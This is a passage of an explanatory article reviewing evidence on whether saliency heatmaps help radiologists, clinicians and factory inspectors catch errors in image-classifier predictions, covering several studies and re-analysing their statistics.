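Researchers first tested whether heatmaps highlight the right place. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions, and all seven located the findings less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complex shapes. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, the team suspected that stretching 14-by-14 maps over images about 2,000 pixels wide caused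 part of the problem. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident, so a well-placed highlight partly repeats the information in a high confidence score.

A heatmap can also highlight the right region when the prediction is wrong. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks with masks of the regions that experts considered important. The networks performed better on new data, but the improvement was not closely related to how far their heatmaps had shifted towards those regions.

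*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the model-randomisation test, which checks whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. The test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what it learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces a score back to individual pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome varies with the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version.

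A method that passes this test produces maps that reflect the model, including its mistakes. Such maps are useful for developers, but the maps for wrong predictions may look no different from the maps for correct ones.

### A test on 25,554 chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested directly whether heatmaps distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and relates them to one another. They then tested both networks on X-rays of new patients from the same hospital and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as an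 enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, counted as one decision, which made 303,768 decisions per network.

Each network flagged a finding when its score for that finding exceeded a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

The heatmaps often highlighted the wrong area. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists outlined in 57.5% of cases for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the area in 88.8% of cases. Among all the outlined findings at Stanford that the convolutional network correctly flagged, the hottest point was inside the outline 68.7% of the time. A reader who rejected every flag whose hottest point was outside the outline would have rejected nearly a third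 of these correct flags.

To summarise each map in one number, Chapagai and colleagues used what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the heat that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

A separate program outlined the lungs and heart, and the researchers drew a slightly enlarged boundary around them to define the chest. Enrichment is the chest's share of the heat divided by its share of the image. If the chest covers half the image and receives 80% of the heat, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map that spreads its heat evenly scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

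The next test was whether correct flags had higher enrichment than wrong ones. The measure in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Confidence is how far the network's score is above the threshold. The last column shows how much the measure changed when enrichment was added to a detector that already used confidence and the agreement between the network's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image.

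| Network and hospital | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

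Enrichment was close to useless at NIH and Stanford. It was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there confidence was more informative. LIME and SHAP, which divides the score among the pixels, gave similar results on smaller samples. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 from adding enrichment to a detector calibrated at NIH, for either network at any hospital.

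Enrichment was informative in Hanoi, but adding it made the convolutional network's detector worse there because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat that heat as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. When Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi, enrichment received a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009 and could have been chance. After local recalibration, the intervals for flags exclude gains above 0.024 at every hospital.

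Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Within a single type of finding, enrichment was typically near chance at both hospitals (medians of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi). If a network often flags a finding whose evidence lies well inside the chest, and those flags are usually right, enrichment will look informative overall without helping anyone judge a particular flag. The NIH labels also came from software that read radiology reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably real findings.

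A reader with limited time might trust only the better half of the flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Why wrong flags come with plausible maps

For the convolutional network, the arithmetic explains part of this result. After the last feature maps, the network uses global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average over all $Z$ positions. It then multiplies each average by a learned weight $w_k^c$ and adds a constant $b^c$ to get the score for class $c$:

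$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}\right)$$

The order of the sums makes no difference, so one can first add up the weighted channels at each position and then average over the positions. The weighted total at each position, $M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$, forms what researchers call the class activation map. The equation then becomes

$$\sum_i\sum_j M^c_{ij} = Z\,(y^c - b^c)$$

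The values in the class activation map add up to the class score, apart from the constant and the factor $Z$. Raising one value in channel $k$ by one raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the channel that weight. For such a network, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero.

A map with four positions might have the values 6, 2, 0 and −4. Their average is 1, so the score is 1 above the constant. Another image with the value 1 at all four positions would get the same score. The location of the heat therefore adds information beyond the score, but the total amount of heat does not.

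Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a rearrangement of the evidence in the score, not an independent measurement. If a harmless shadow raises the lesion score, the same network activity turns the shadow red on the map. A doctor who treats the red patch as further evidence of a lesion is counting the same evidence twice. The map also looks plausible because the shadow lies in the chest, as a lesion would. This identity between map and score doesn't hold for the transformer, which lacks the pooling step, but its maps were no better at exposing wrong flags.

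### Missed findings

The networks also missed more cases when used at another hospital. The convolutional network detected 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) at Stanford, down from 42.4% at NIH, because the NIH threshold did not suit the Stanford images.

Chapagai and colleagues also computed maps for findings the networks had not flagged, and for the convolutional network these contained more information than the maps for flags. In Hanoi, a missed finding had higher enrichment than a correct all-clear in about 78% of pairs. The missed findings were mostly near misses, with strong evidence in the chest that fell just short of the threshold. A score just below the threshold indicates the same thing, so enrichment added almost nothing to confidence when the detector came from NIH. Recalibrating with local cases produced gains of 0.02 to 0.05 for the convolutional network at both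 outside sites and for the transformer at Stanford.

The gains appeared only after the researchers supplied correct answers from the new hospital, which fits the theorem that the map alone can't reveal errors. A radiologist also could not easily use this information, because the screen would have to show a map for every finding the AI did not report, and most of those maps would be for findings the AI had correctly ruled out.

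### What the number misses

Enrichment measures whether the heat falls on the chest, but not whether there is a lesion under the patch. A false alarm in a healthy part of the lung, or a wrong diagnosis at the right place, can therefore score as high as a correct flag. Enrichment could only identify wrong flags that rest on something outside the chest, such as a hospital tag, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had less heat on the chest than an even spread would give. Its failure is strong evidence against automatic monitors that use it, and against the idea that a sensibly placed patch makes a finding more credible. It is much weaker evidence about whether a radiologist could spot an error by looking under the patch and recognising a nipple shadow. Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers.

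People with medical training may not read the maps much better. Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, how well heatmaps of brain tumours matched their clinical judgment. Their average ratings correlated only moderately (0.43) with the computed scores, which could mean that they saw things the scores missed. But they agreed little with one another (0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they mostly did not see the same things. Six raters are too few to settle this. Jin and colleagues also observed that the doctors tended to assume the map faithfully showed how the model had reached its decision, and accepted or rejected the prediction according to how plausible the map looked.

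## Factory workers and radiologists: the experiments behind the positive claim

People who know the material may look at the area a heatmap marks in red and recognise an error that no statistic of the heatmap reveals, so the two-part claim needs to be tested with them. Senoner and colleagues ran experiments with factory workers and with radiologists, and the results are among the strongest evidence in favour of heatmaps. In both experiments, people with heatmaps made better decisions overall than people who saw only the prediction. Factory workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, which supports both parts of the claim. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones.

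### Circuit boards in Zug

The factory experiment took place on site in June and July 2021. The 56 participants were the entire available workforce of one shift. After exclusions, 48 remained, with an average of 13.8 years' experience. Of these, 22 saw only the quality score and 26 also saw a heatmap.

Everyone judged the same 200 photographs in random order, 50 of each of four types of board. In each set of 50, 7 showed a defect, such as a missing, wrong or faulty component. Both groups had a picture of a faultless board on the screen. The instructions warned that the AI could make mistakes but did not give its error rate.

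Workers who saw heatmaps averaged 96.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.6% for those who saw only the AI's predictions, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps caught 93.0% of the defective boards, compared with 82.0% for those without. The AI on its own had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps beat it.

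Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of correct predictions, compared with 93.5% for workers without them, and overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4%. The heatmaps did not slow the work, which typically took 4.88 seconds per board with them and 5.01 seconds without.

### The same boards, judged by non-experts

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people from Amazon MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They added a group that had no AI and saw only the board and the faultless reference picture. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% in this group, 81.4% in the prediction-only group and 87.6% in the heatmap group.

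The follow rate rose from 92.9% without heatmaps to 95.2% with them, and the overrule rate rose from 65.8% to 79.1%. Senoner and colleagues had noted that non-experts typically use explanations less well than experts because they lack knowledge of the subject. Yet the non-experts' overrule rate rose by 13.3 points, compared with 10.5 for the workers, though the workers had less room to improve. Spotting a difference between two photographs of a circuit board apparently takes little expertise.

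The non-experts in the analysis were a select group. Of the 861 who started, 117 gave up, 152 failed the tutorial and 92 ran out of time. Senoner and colleagues excluded another 70, nearly all because they had approved every board. Of the remaining 430, 288 had worked with the AI.

### Chest X-rays

The radiologists took part online in February and March 2024. The final sample was 113 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.5 years in the job. There were 61 in the prediction-only group and 52 in the heatmap group. For each of 50 chest X-rays, they judged whether at least one lung lesion was visible. Seven of the X-rays showed a lesion. They could enlarge any part of the image, and they typically spent between ten and eleven seconds on each X-ray, with or without a heatmap.

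Radiologists' balanced accuracy averaged 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from X-rays without a lesion. These figures imply that the prediction-only group correctly cleared 67.8% of the lesion-free X-rays (2 × 79.1 − 90.4) and the heatmap group cleared 77.2% (2 × 83.8 − 90.4).

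Senoner and colleagues attribute the equal detection rates to caution. Missing a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for a CT scan, so radiologists in both groups reported a lesion when in doubt. This caution also explains much of the radiologists' disagreement with the AI. The AI alone missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average but raised many false alarms.

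The follow rate rose from 72.4% to 82.1%. Most of this increase must have come from X-rays that the AI had correctly cleared, because these made up 40 of its 45 correct predictions and radiologists did not get better or worse at detecting lesions. Heatmaps therefore seem to have reassured radiologists about healthy lungs, and the radiologists missed no more of the seven lesions with heatmaps than without them.

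The average radiologist overruled 57.7% of wrong predictions in the prediction-only group and 50.8% in the heatmap group. The heatmap group therefore accepted more wrong predictions, about half rather than about two in five.

### Better discrimination or more agreement?

The table adds discrimination ($d'$) and general readiness to agree ($c$, which is more negative when people agree more readily), both calculated from each group's average rates.

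| Participants and condition | Balanced accuracy | Follow rate | Overrule rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, prediction only | 88.6% | 93.5% | 86.4% | 2.61 | −0.21 |
| Workers, heatmap | 96.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4.06 | −0.17 |
| Non-experts, prediction only | 81.4% | 92.9% | 65.8% | 1.88 | −0.53 |
| Non-experts, heatmap | 87.6% | 95.2% | 79.1% | 2.47 | −0.43 |
| Radiologists, prediction only | 79.1% | 72.4% | 57.7% | 0.79 | −0.20 |
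| Radiologists, heatmap | 83.8% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 0.94 | −0.45 |

For the circuit boards, discrimination between correct and wrong predictions improved a lot, while readiness to agree with the AI barely changed. The direction is clear, but the exact value of 4.06 means little because $d'$ is very sensitive to small changes when both rates are close to 100%.

The radiologists, by contrast, became much readier to agree with the AI, while their discrimination improved only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.94. If their discrimination had stayed at 0.79 and they had only lowered their threshold for agreeing until they followed 82.1% of the correct predictions, they would have overruled about 45% of the wrong ones. They actually overruled 50.8%, so the heatmaps may have helped them judge the AI a little better. The evidence for this is weak, though, because there were so few wrong predictions that the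 six-point difference amounts to less than a third of an X-ray per radiologist.

Radiologists who saw heatmaps reported hardly any more trust in the AI afterwards than those who didn't, with average ratings of 4.07 and 3.87 out of 7. The two groups also thought the AI about equally likely to make a bad estimate (4.02 and 3.93). Questionnaires are a rough guide, though. Factory workers in the prediction-only group, who had seen no explanations, still gave an average of 4.59 out of 7 when asked whether the AI provided clear explanations for its outputs.

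### Five wrong predictions in each experiment

The overrule rates rest on very few images. The AI's published results are enough to work out how many. In the factory, it detected 92.9% of the 28 defective boards, which is 26, so it missed 2. Its balanced accuracy of 95.6% then gives the share of faultless boards that it cleared:

$$2 \times 95.6\% - 92.9\% = 98.3\%$$

This is 169 of the 172 faultless boards, so there were 3 false alarms. For the X-rays, the AI detected 71.4% of the 7 lesions, which is 5, and missed 2. Its balanced accuracy was 82.2%, so

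$$2 \times 82.2\% - 71.4\% = 93.0\%$$

The AI correctly classified 40 of the 43 X-rays without a lesion, which again leaves 3 false alarms. It was therefore wrong on 5 of 200 boards and 5 of 50 X-rays. Senoner and colleagues report these counts in a supplement to their preprint, which gives the same main results as the published paper.

With five wrong predictions per person, the percentages can be turned back into decisions:

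| Participants | Prediction only: wrong predictions overruled | Heatmap: wrong predictions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 95 of 110 | 126 of 130 |
| Non-experts | 497 of 755 | 542 of 685 |
| Radiologists | 176 of 305 | 132 of 260 |

The fall in overruling among the radiologists could be chance. Senoner and colleagues report no test for this difference, but a rough two-sided test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.10. That test treats all the decisions as independent, although each radiologist made five of them. The same calculation gives a range from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 1, so a large improvement on these five X-rays is unlikely.

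The main problem is that every radiologist saw the same five errors, and recruiting more radiologists would not solve it. A single X-ray with an unusually persuasive heatmap could account for the whole difference if the heatmap lowered the overrule rate on that image by 35 points and the rates on the other four didn't change. Similarly, one board on which the heatmap made the error obvious could produce the whole rise in the factory experiment if the overrule rate for that board went up by 53 points. The factory workers' p-value of 0.007 is a reason to think that other workers would react similarly to these five boards, but not that the effect would extend to other errors. The non-experts judged the same boards, so their results confirm the effect in other people but not on other errors.

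In the factory, heatmaps helped workers both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, but about 95% of the additional right decisions came from following correct predictions. The AI was right on 195 boards, so a rise of 5.1 points in the follow rate means about ten more right decisions per worker. The rise in the overrule rate added about half a decision per worker.

The AI's five errors in each experiment were of two kinds, and the paper combines them in a single overrule rate. Workers with heatmaps accepted only 4 wrong predictions in total, so even if all 4 were missed defects, these workers caught 48 of the 52 defects that the AI had missed. A high score and a heatmap that showed nothing suspicious evidently did not stop them from checking for defects, at least on these two boards.

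Together, the radiologists with heatmaps found 329 of the 364 lesions (90.4%). The AI had flagged at most 260 of these, so at least 69 were among the 104 it had missed. These radiologists accepted 128 wrong predictions, of which at most 35 were therefore missed lesions and at least 93 were false alarms. They accepted at least 60% of the AI's false alarms, compared with at least 48% in the prediction-only group. Because these are minimum figures, they don't prove that heatmaps made false alarms more persuasive. But most of the wrong predictions accepted with heatmaps were false alarms, in which the heatmap puts a red patch on healthy tissue.

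### Why boards and X-rays might differ

The most obvious difference is the reference picture, which has no equivalent for X-rays. Senoner and colleagues chose circuit boards for the non-experts because of this. The non-experts' results fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since these people had the picture but no experience with the product.

The heatmaps also contained different information. One small wrong component may hardly change a board's overall similarity to faultless ones, so the score could stay above 90 even when the anomaly map showed the error. Dust or unusual lighting, which Senoner and colleagues mention as causes of wrong predictions, could lower a good board's score, but a worker could see that the highlighted patch covered a speck of dust. When the AI raised a false alarm on an X-ray, the Grad-CAM map only marked the shadow that had misled it.

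The radiologists' results would probably not have changed much with a heatmap method other than Grad-CAM. Senoner and colleagues computed maps with two other methods for the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged. On average, the Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.92 with one method's maps and 0.63 with the other's. However, all three methods could agree on a patch that covers healthy tissue.

The AI's errors were easier to recognise on the boards than in the radiology images. Without heatmaps, workers overruled 86.4% of the errors, while radiologists overruled 57.7%, not much more than the 50% expected from guessing.

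The AI was also more accurate in the factory, where it was right on 97.5% of the images, compared with 90% of the X-rays. This may be one reason workers followed it so readily. It is a less plausible reason why they were better at overruling its mistakes, because people usually have less reason to doubt a more reliable AI.

The experiments differ in all these respects, and also in the participants' profession and whether they worked on site or online, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered. Heatmaps also do not always encourage careful checking in factories. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), a study of mould inspection, suggests that they can discourage people from putting effort into their own analysis.

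### Tests and exclusions

Senoner and colleagues registered four hypotheses before collecting data. The fourth is about the follow rate, and none is about the overrule rate. They predict in the paper's introduction that heatmaps help people reject wrong advice, but the factory result that supports this prediction did not come from one of the registered tests.

The tests of follow and overrule rates were one-sided, checking only for improvement with heatmaps. For the factory workers, doubling the p-values to approximate two-sided tests gives about 0.02 for following and 0.01 for overruling, so the conclusions are the same with either kind of test. But the one-sided test of the radiologists' overrule rate could not have detected harm, however large.

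The factory analysis excluded six of the 28 workers in the prediction-only group, five of them because they ran out of time, but only two of the 28 in the heatmap group. One of the registered rules also removed anyone whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their group's average, which makes the sample depend on the outcome. These exclusions did not create the main result, since the difference in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points with all 56 workers included, slightly larger than the published 7.7.

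The radiologists' result is a little more fragile. Their improvement in balanced accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 5.3 points depending on the combination of exclusion rules, and under one combination it was no longer statistically significant. The radiologists with heatmaps also had more experience on average (15.4 years, compared with 11.9), but adjusting for this barely changed the improvement.

Neither expert experiment had a group without AI, so it is unclear whether the radiologists would have done better or worse without it. Senoner and colleagues left out such a group to make the two groups they cared about most larger.

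Julian Senoner and Bernhard Kratzwald, two of the researchers, carried out the factory experiment and have a commercial interest in its application. According to Tech.eu's *EthonAI secures €15.3M Series A for AI-Driven manufacturing analytics* (2024), they founded EthonAI in 2021, the year of the experiment. The company sells software that helps manufacturers spot defects. Siemens says EthonAI grew out of its collaboration with the two founders when they were doctoral students. The preregistration and public analysis code offer some protection against bias, and an independent repetition with new boards would offer more.

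### How Senoner and colleagues read the results

Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are a powerful decision aid and that their findings probably apply to other visual inspection tasks. They attribute the better performance to experts with heatmaps being more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and less likely to overrule wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues give the radiologists' two overrule rates in a single sentence and do not discuss the fall. They acknowledge that people's biases towards AI may extend to its explanations, but argue that measuring overall performance takes such biases into account. Overall performance does include the loss from accepting more wrong predictions, but in the radiology experiment that loss was small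 compared with the gain from following more correct ones, because the AI was right nine times out of ten.

The limits the researchers name include testing one kind of task and one kind of explanation in both experiments, and the fact that explanations can be unreliable. They also note that 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than experts would normally see. They consider this a minor problem because both groups saw the same images.

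Using the same images makes the comparison fair, but heatmaps might not have the same effect in a clinic. Senoner and colleagues cite an estimate that about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a lung nodule, which would be 20 in 10,000. With the error rates from the experiment, the AI would miss about 6 of them and raise about 700 false alarms. These rates come from a handful of images, so the numbers are rough. Still, almost all of the AI's errors would be false alarms, which radiologists in the experiment often accepted. In the experiment, five of the AI's eight lesion flags were right. In this clinic, only about 14 in 710 would be right, and radiologists would presumably become much more suspicious of flags, with or without a heatmap.

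## Randomised experiments with clinicians

In the X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues, the AI was wrong on only five images, too few to settle whether heatmaps change how often doctors overrule it. Three other experiments gave clinicians a much larger share of bad advice. In the first, half of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. In the second, the AI was wrong 30% of the time, and the errors were a network's real mistakes. In the third, the AI was wrong 25% of the time, and the researchers made up the errors.

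### Biased predictions in acute respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heatmaps on cases of acute respiratory failure. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), and some patients have more than one. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely each cause was.

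The clinicians each judged two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They also each judged six patients with AI predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Models can also learn such shortcuts from ordinary data. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, points out that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to predict a lower risk for women.

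The table shows how far accuracy moved from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Source of the predictions | Prediction only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have prevented some of the harm or slightly added to it. Even a 7.2-point gain would be well short of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased predictions. This counts against relying on explanations as a safeguard. Malcom and Smith note that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make an AI's logic transparent so that clinicians can review its reasoning.

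The results don't support the rival expectation, that heatmaps mainly make clinicians readier to agree with the model, either. In that case, clinicians shown heatmaps would have gained more from good predictions and lost more from bad ones, so the accuracy gap between standard and biased models would have been wider for them. Accuracy was 14.2 points lower with biased models than with standard ones in the prediction-only group, and 13.5 points lower in the heatmap group. These figures only approximate how well clinicians followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones, because a standard model can be wrong and a model that predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80 will sometimes be right.

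### Why odd-looking heatmaps did not undo the harm

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so these models' errors should have been among the easiest to spot. Clinicians only had to judge whether the highlighted feature was relevant, and Chen and colleagues expected heatmaps to support that kind of judgment.

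Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". To do so, the clinician first has to notice that the patch marks bone. On a frontal chest X-ray the ribs cross the lungs, so a patch over a rib also covers lung tissue and can easily be mistaken for a patch marking the lung. The clinician then has to guess that the model treats thin bones as a sign of old age, and old age as a sign of pneumonia. Someone who has never heard of such shortcuts has little reason to guess this.

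A clinician who works it out still has to diagnose the patient, since an old patient may really have pneumonia. Ignoring the AI only returns the clinician to unaided judgment, which was right 73% of the time. The experiment cannot show which of these steps clinicians got wrong, and the step may have differed from one clinician to another.

### Did the biased models make heatmaps look less useful?

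With standard models, heatmaps added 1.5 points to accuracy, compared with gains of 4.7 and 7.7 points in balanced accuracy in the two expert experiments by Senoner and colleagues. Senoner and colleagues discuss an earlier study with the same gain and design, in which participants also saw systematically biased AI. They suggest that the biased AI may have lowered participants' trust, which could explain the smaller effect.

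That is possible, but clinicians who lost 11 points when shown biased predictions cannot have become very distrustful. Clinicians with and without heatmaps both saw biased predictions, so a general loss of trust should have affected both groups. It could shrink the difference between the groups only if clinicians with heatmaps lost more trust, perhaps because the odd patches made them suspicious. But then they should have done clearly better with the biased predictions, and the data don't show that they did.

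There are simpler reasons to expect a small gain. The clinicians in the Michigan experiment could also use symptoms and laboratory results, while the heatmap covered only the X-ray. They had to consider three diagnoses, whereas the radiologists in the other experiment looked for a single kind of abnormality. Even if the objection is right about how much heatmaps help when the AI is good, it gives no reason to think that they protect people when the AI is bad.

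### Heatmaps against written explanations

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with short written explanations. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's prediction alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The order of the conditions was random. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the same network made all the predictions.

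For every X-ray, the AI named one finding, such as pneumonia or a collapsed part of the lung, and participants answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Three experienced radiologists had decided beforehand whether the AI was right. The AI made its errors itself, but Kayser and colleagues chose 80 of 160 cases so that it was right on 70%. It was therefore wrong on 24 X-rays, about six per participant in each condition. Because the AI always named a finding, all 24 errors were false alarms, and the experiment did not test cases in which the AI wrongly said a finding was absent.

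Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. The network's last feature maps were only 7 by 7, so each heatmap stretched 49 values across the whole chest image. The written explanations came from a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports. It took the image features and the predicted finding, and wrote a sentence or so about the evidence for that finding.

Accuracy averaged over all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. However, participants spent longer on an X-ray with a heatmap (39.6 seconds) or both kinds of explanation (43.1 seconds) than with the prediction alone (36.0 seconds).

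### When the explanation and the advice do not match

The average combines opposite effects, which Kayser and colleagues separated by scoring how correct each explanation was. The three radiologists rated every heatmap and text explanation from 1 to 7. When the AI was right, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding in that image. When the AI was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to features that would be relevant to the finding the AI had named. If the AI wrongly reported pneumonia, its heatmap could therefore score well by highlighting a real shadow that resembles pneumonia. The score measures whether the explanation is medically sound, not whether the heatmap reflects the network's computation.

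Splitting the scores at the median gives four situations:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation scores high** | Convincing | Misleading |
| **Explanation scores low** | Confusing | Revealing |

In one example, the AI wrongly reported bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and highly rated explanations led participants to agree with it. In another, it correctly reported aspiration (food or fluid in the airways), but the explanations were poor and participants did worse than when they saw only the prediction.

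When the quality of the heatmap did not match the correctness of the advice, accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than with no explanation. This figure combines good maps for wrong advice with bad maps for right advice, so it reflects both overreliance and underreliance. For heatmaps and text together, the drop was 3.9 points (p = 0.06).

When quality and correctness matched, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 4.5 points over heatmaps alone. This implies that a well-matched heatmap alone raised accuracy by about two points, less than a badly matched one lowered it. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the combination's gain as 4.3 points, which would mean heatmaps alone produced no gain.) Some effects were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of the well-matched combination remained significant.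 The 4.9-point drop is among the less secure results because its p-value is reported only as below 0.05.

A doctor cannot tell from the screen which of the four situations applies, because convincing and misleading maps both look good, and revealing and confusing maps both look bad. A doctor who trusts good-looking maps will do well only if they usually accompany correct predictions.

In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, wrong advice generally came with much lower scores from the radiologists. This is more encouraging than the test by Chapagai and colleagues, where the share of heat on the chest barely separated right flags from wrong ones. The radiologists considered far more than that share, since they judged whether the marked area made medical sense. But they were experts who also judged whether the finding was there, and the people who need help from a heatmap are less sure of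 both. Kayser and colleagues also picked cases to spread the scores as evenly as possible, so the mix of matches and mismatches is a poor guide to what a hospital would see.

Some evidence suggests that participants used bad heatmaps as a warning. When they rightly rejected the AI's advice, they rated lower-scoring heatmaps as more useful. They gave these ratings after deciding, though, so they may have credited the heatmap with a conclusion they had reached from the X-ray itself.

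### Why text caused more overreliance

When the AI was wrong, participants with only written explanations were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less often than those with both. Participants made about 510 judgments on wrong advice in each condition, so the first difference amounts to about 32 more accepted errors. The effect was strongest when the written explanation was medically sound but the advice was wrong. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when there was no explanation.

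Written explanations also led people to agree more often when the AI was right but the explanation was poor, so their accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps of similarly low quality. Overall, people accepted 67.3% of predictions with written explanations and 63.8% in the other conditions. People seem to have become more willing to agree in general, with little sign that they got better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

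Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trust text more because it sounds assertive and human. This is plausible because the network was trained on radiologists' own sentences, with their usual detail on location, size and certainty, and it generated each explanation to fit the finding it had already predicted. A false alarm therefore came with the kind of sentence a colleague would write about a real finding. A heatmap for the same false alarm leaves the reader to work out what the patch is supposed to mean, which makes doubt more likely.

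Participants' opinions fit this account. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, behind no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Yet the radiologists had generally scored the heatmaps as more correct than the texts. Those scores are hard to compare directly because a sentence makes more specific claims that can be wrong. Participants' preferences clearly did not predict which explanation kept them from accepting errors.

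Text does not always have this effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared several formats of written explanation in a randomised experiment with radiologists. According to LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, step-by-step explanations could expose the AI's assumptions and help doctors assess its advice critically, while short answers and bare lists could foster misplaced confidence. A step-by-step explanation gives readers more to check than the single sentences in the chest X-ray experiment did, because they can check each step separately.

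### A newer comparison on skin disease

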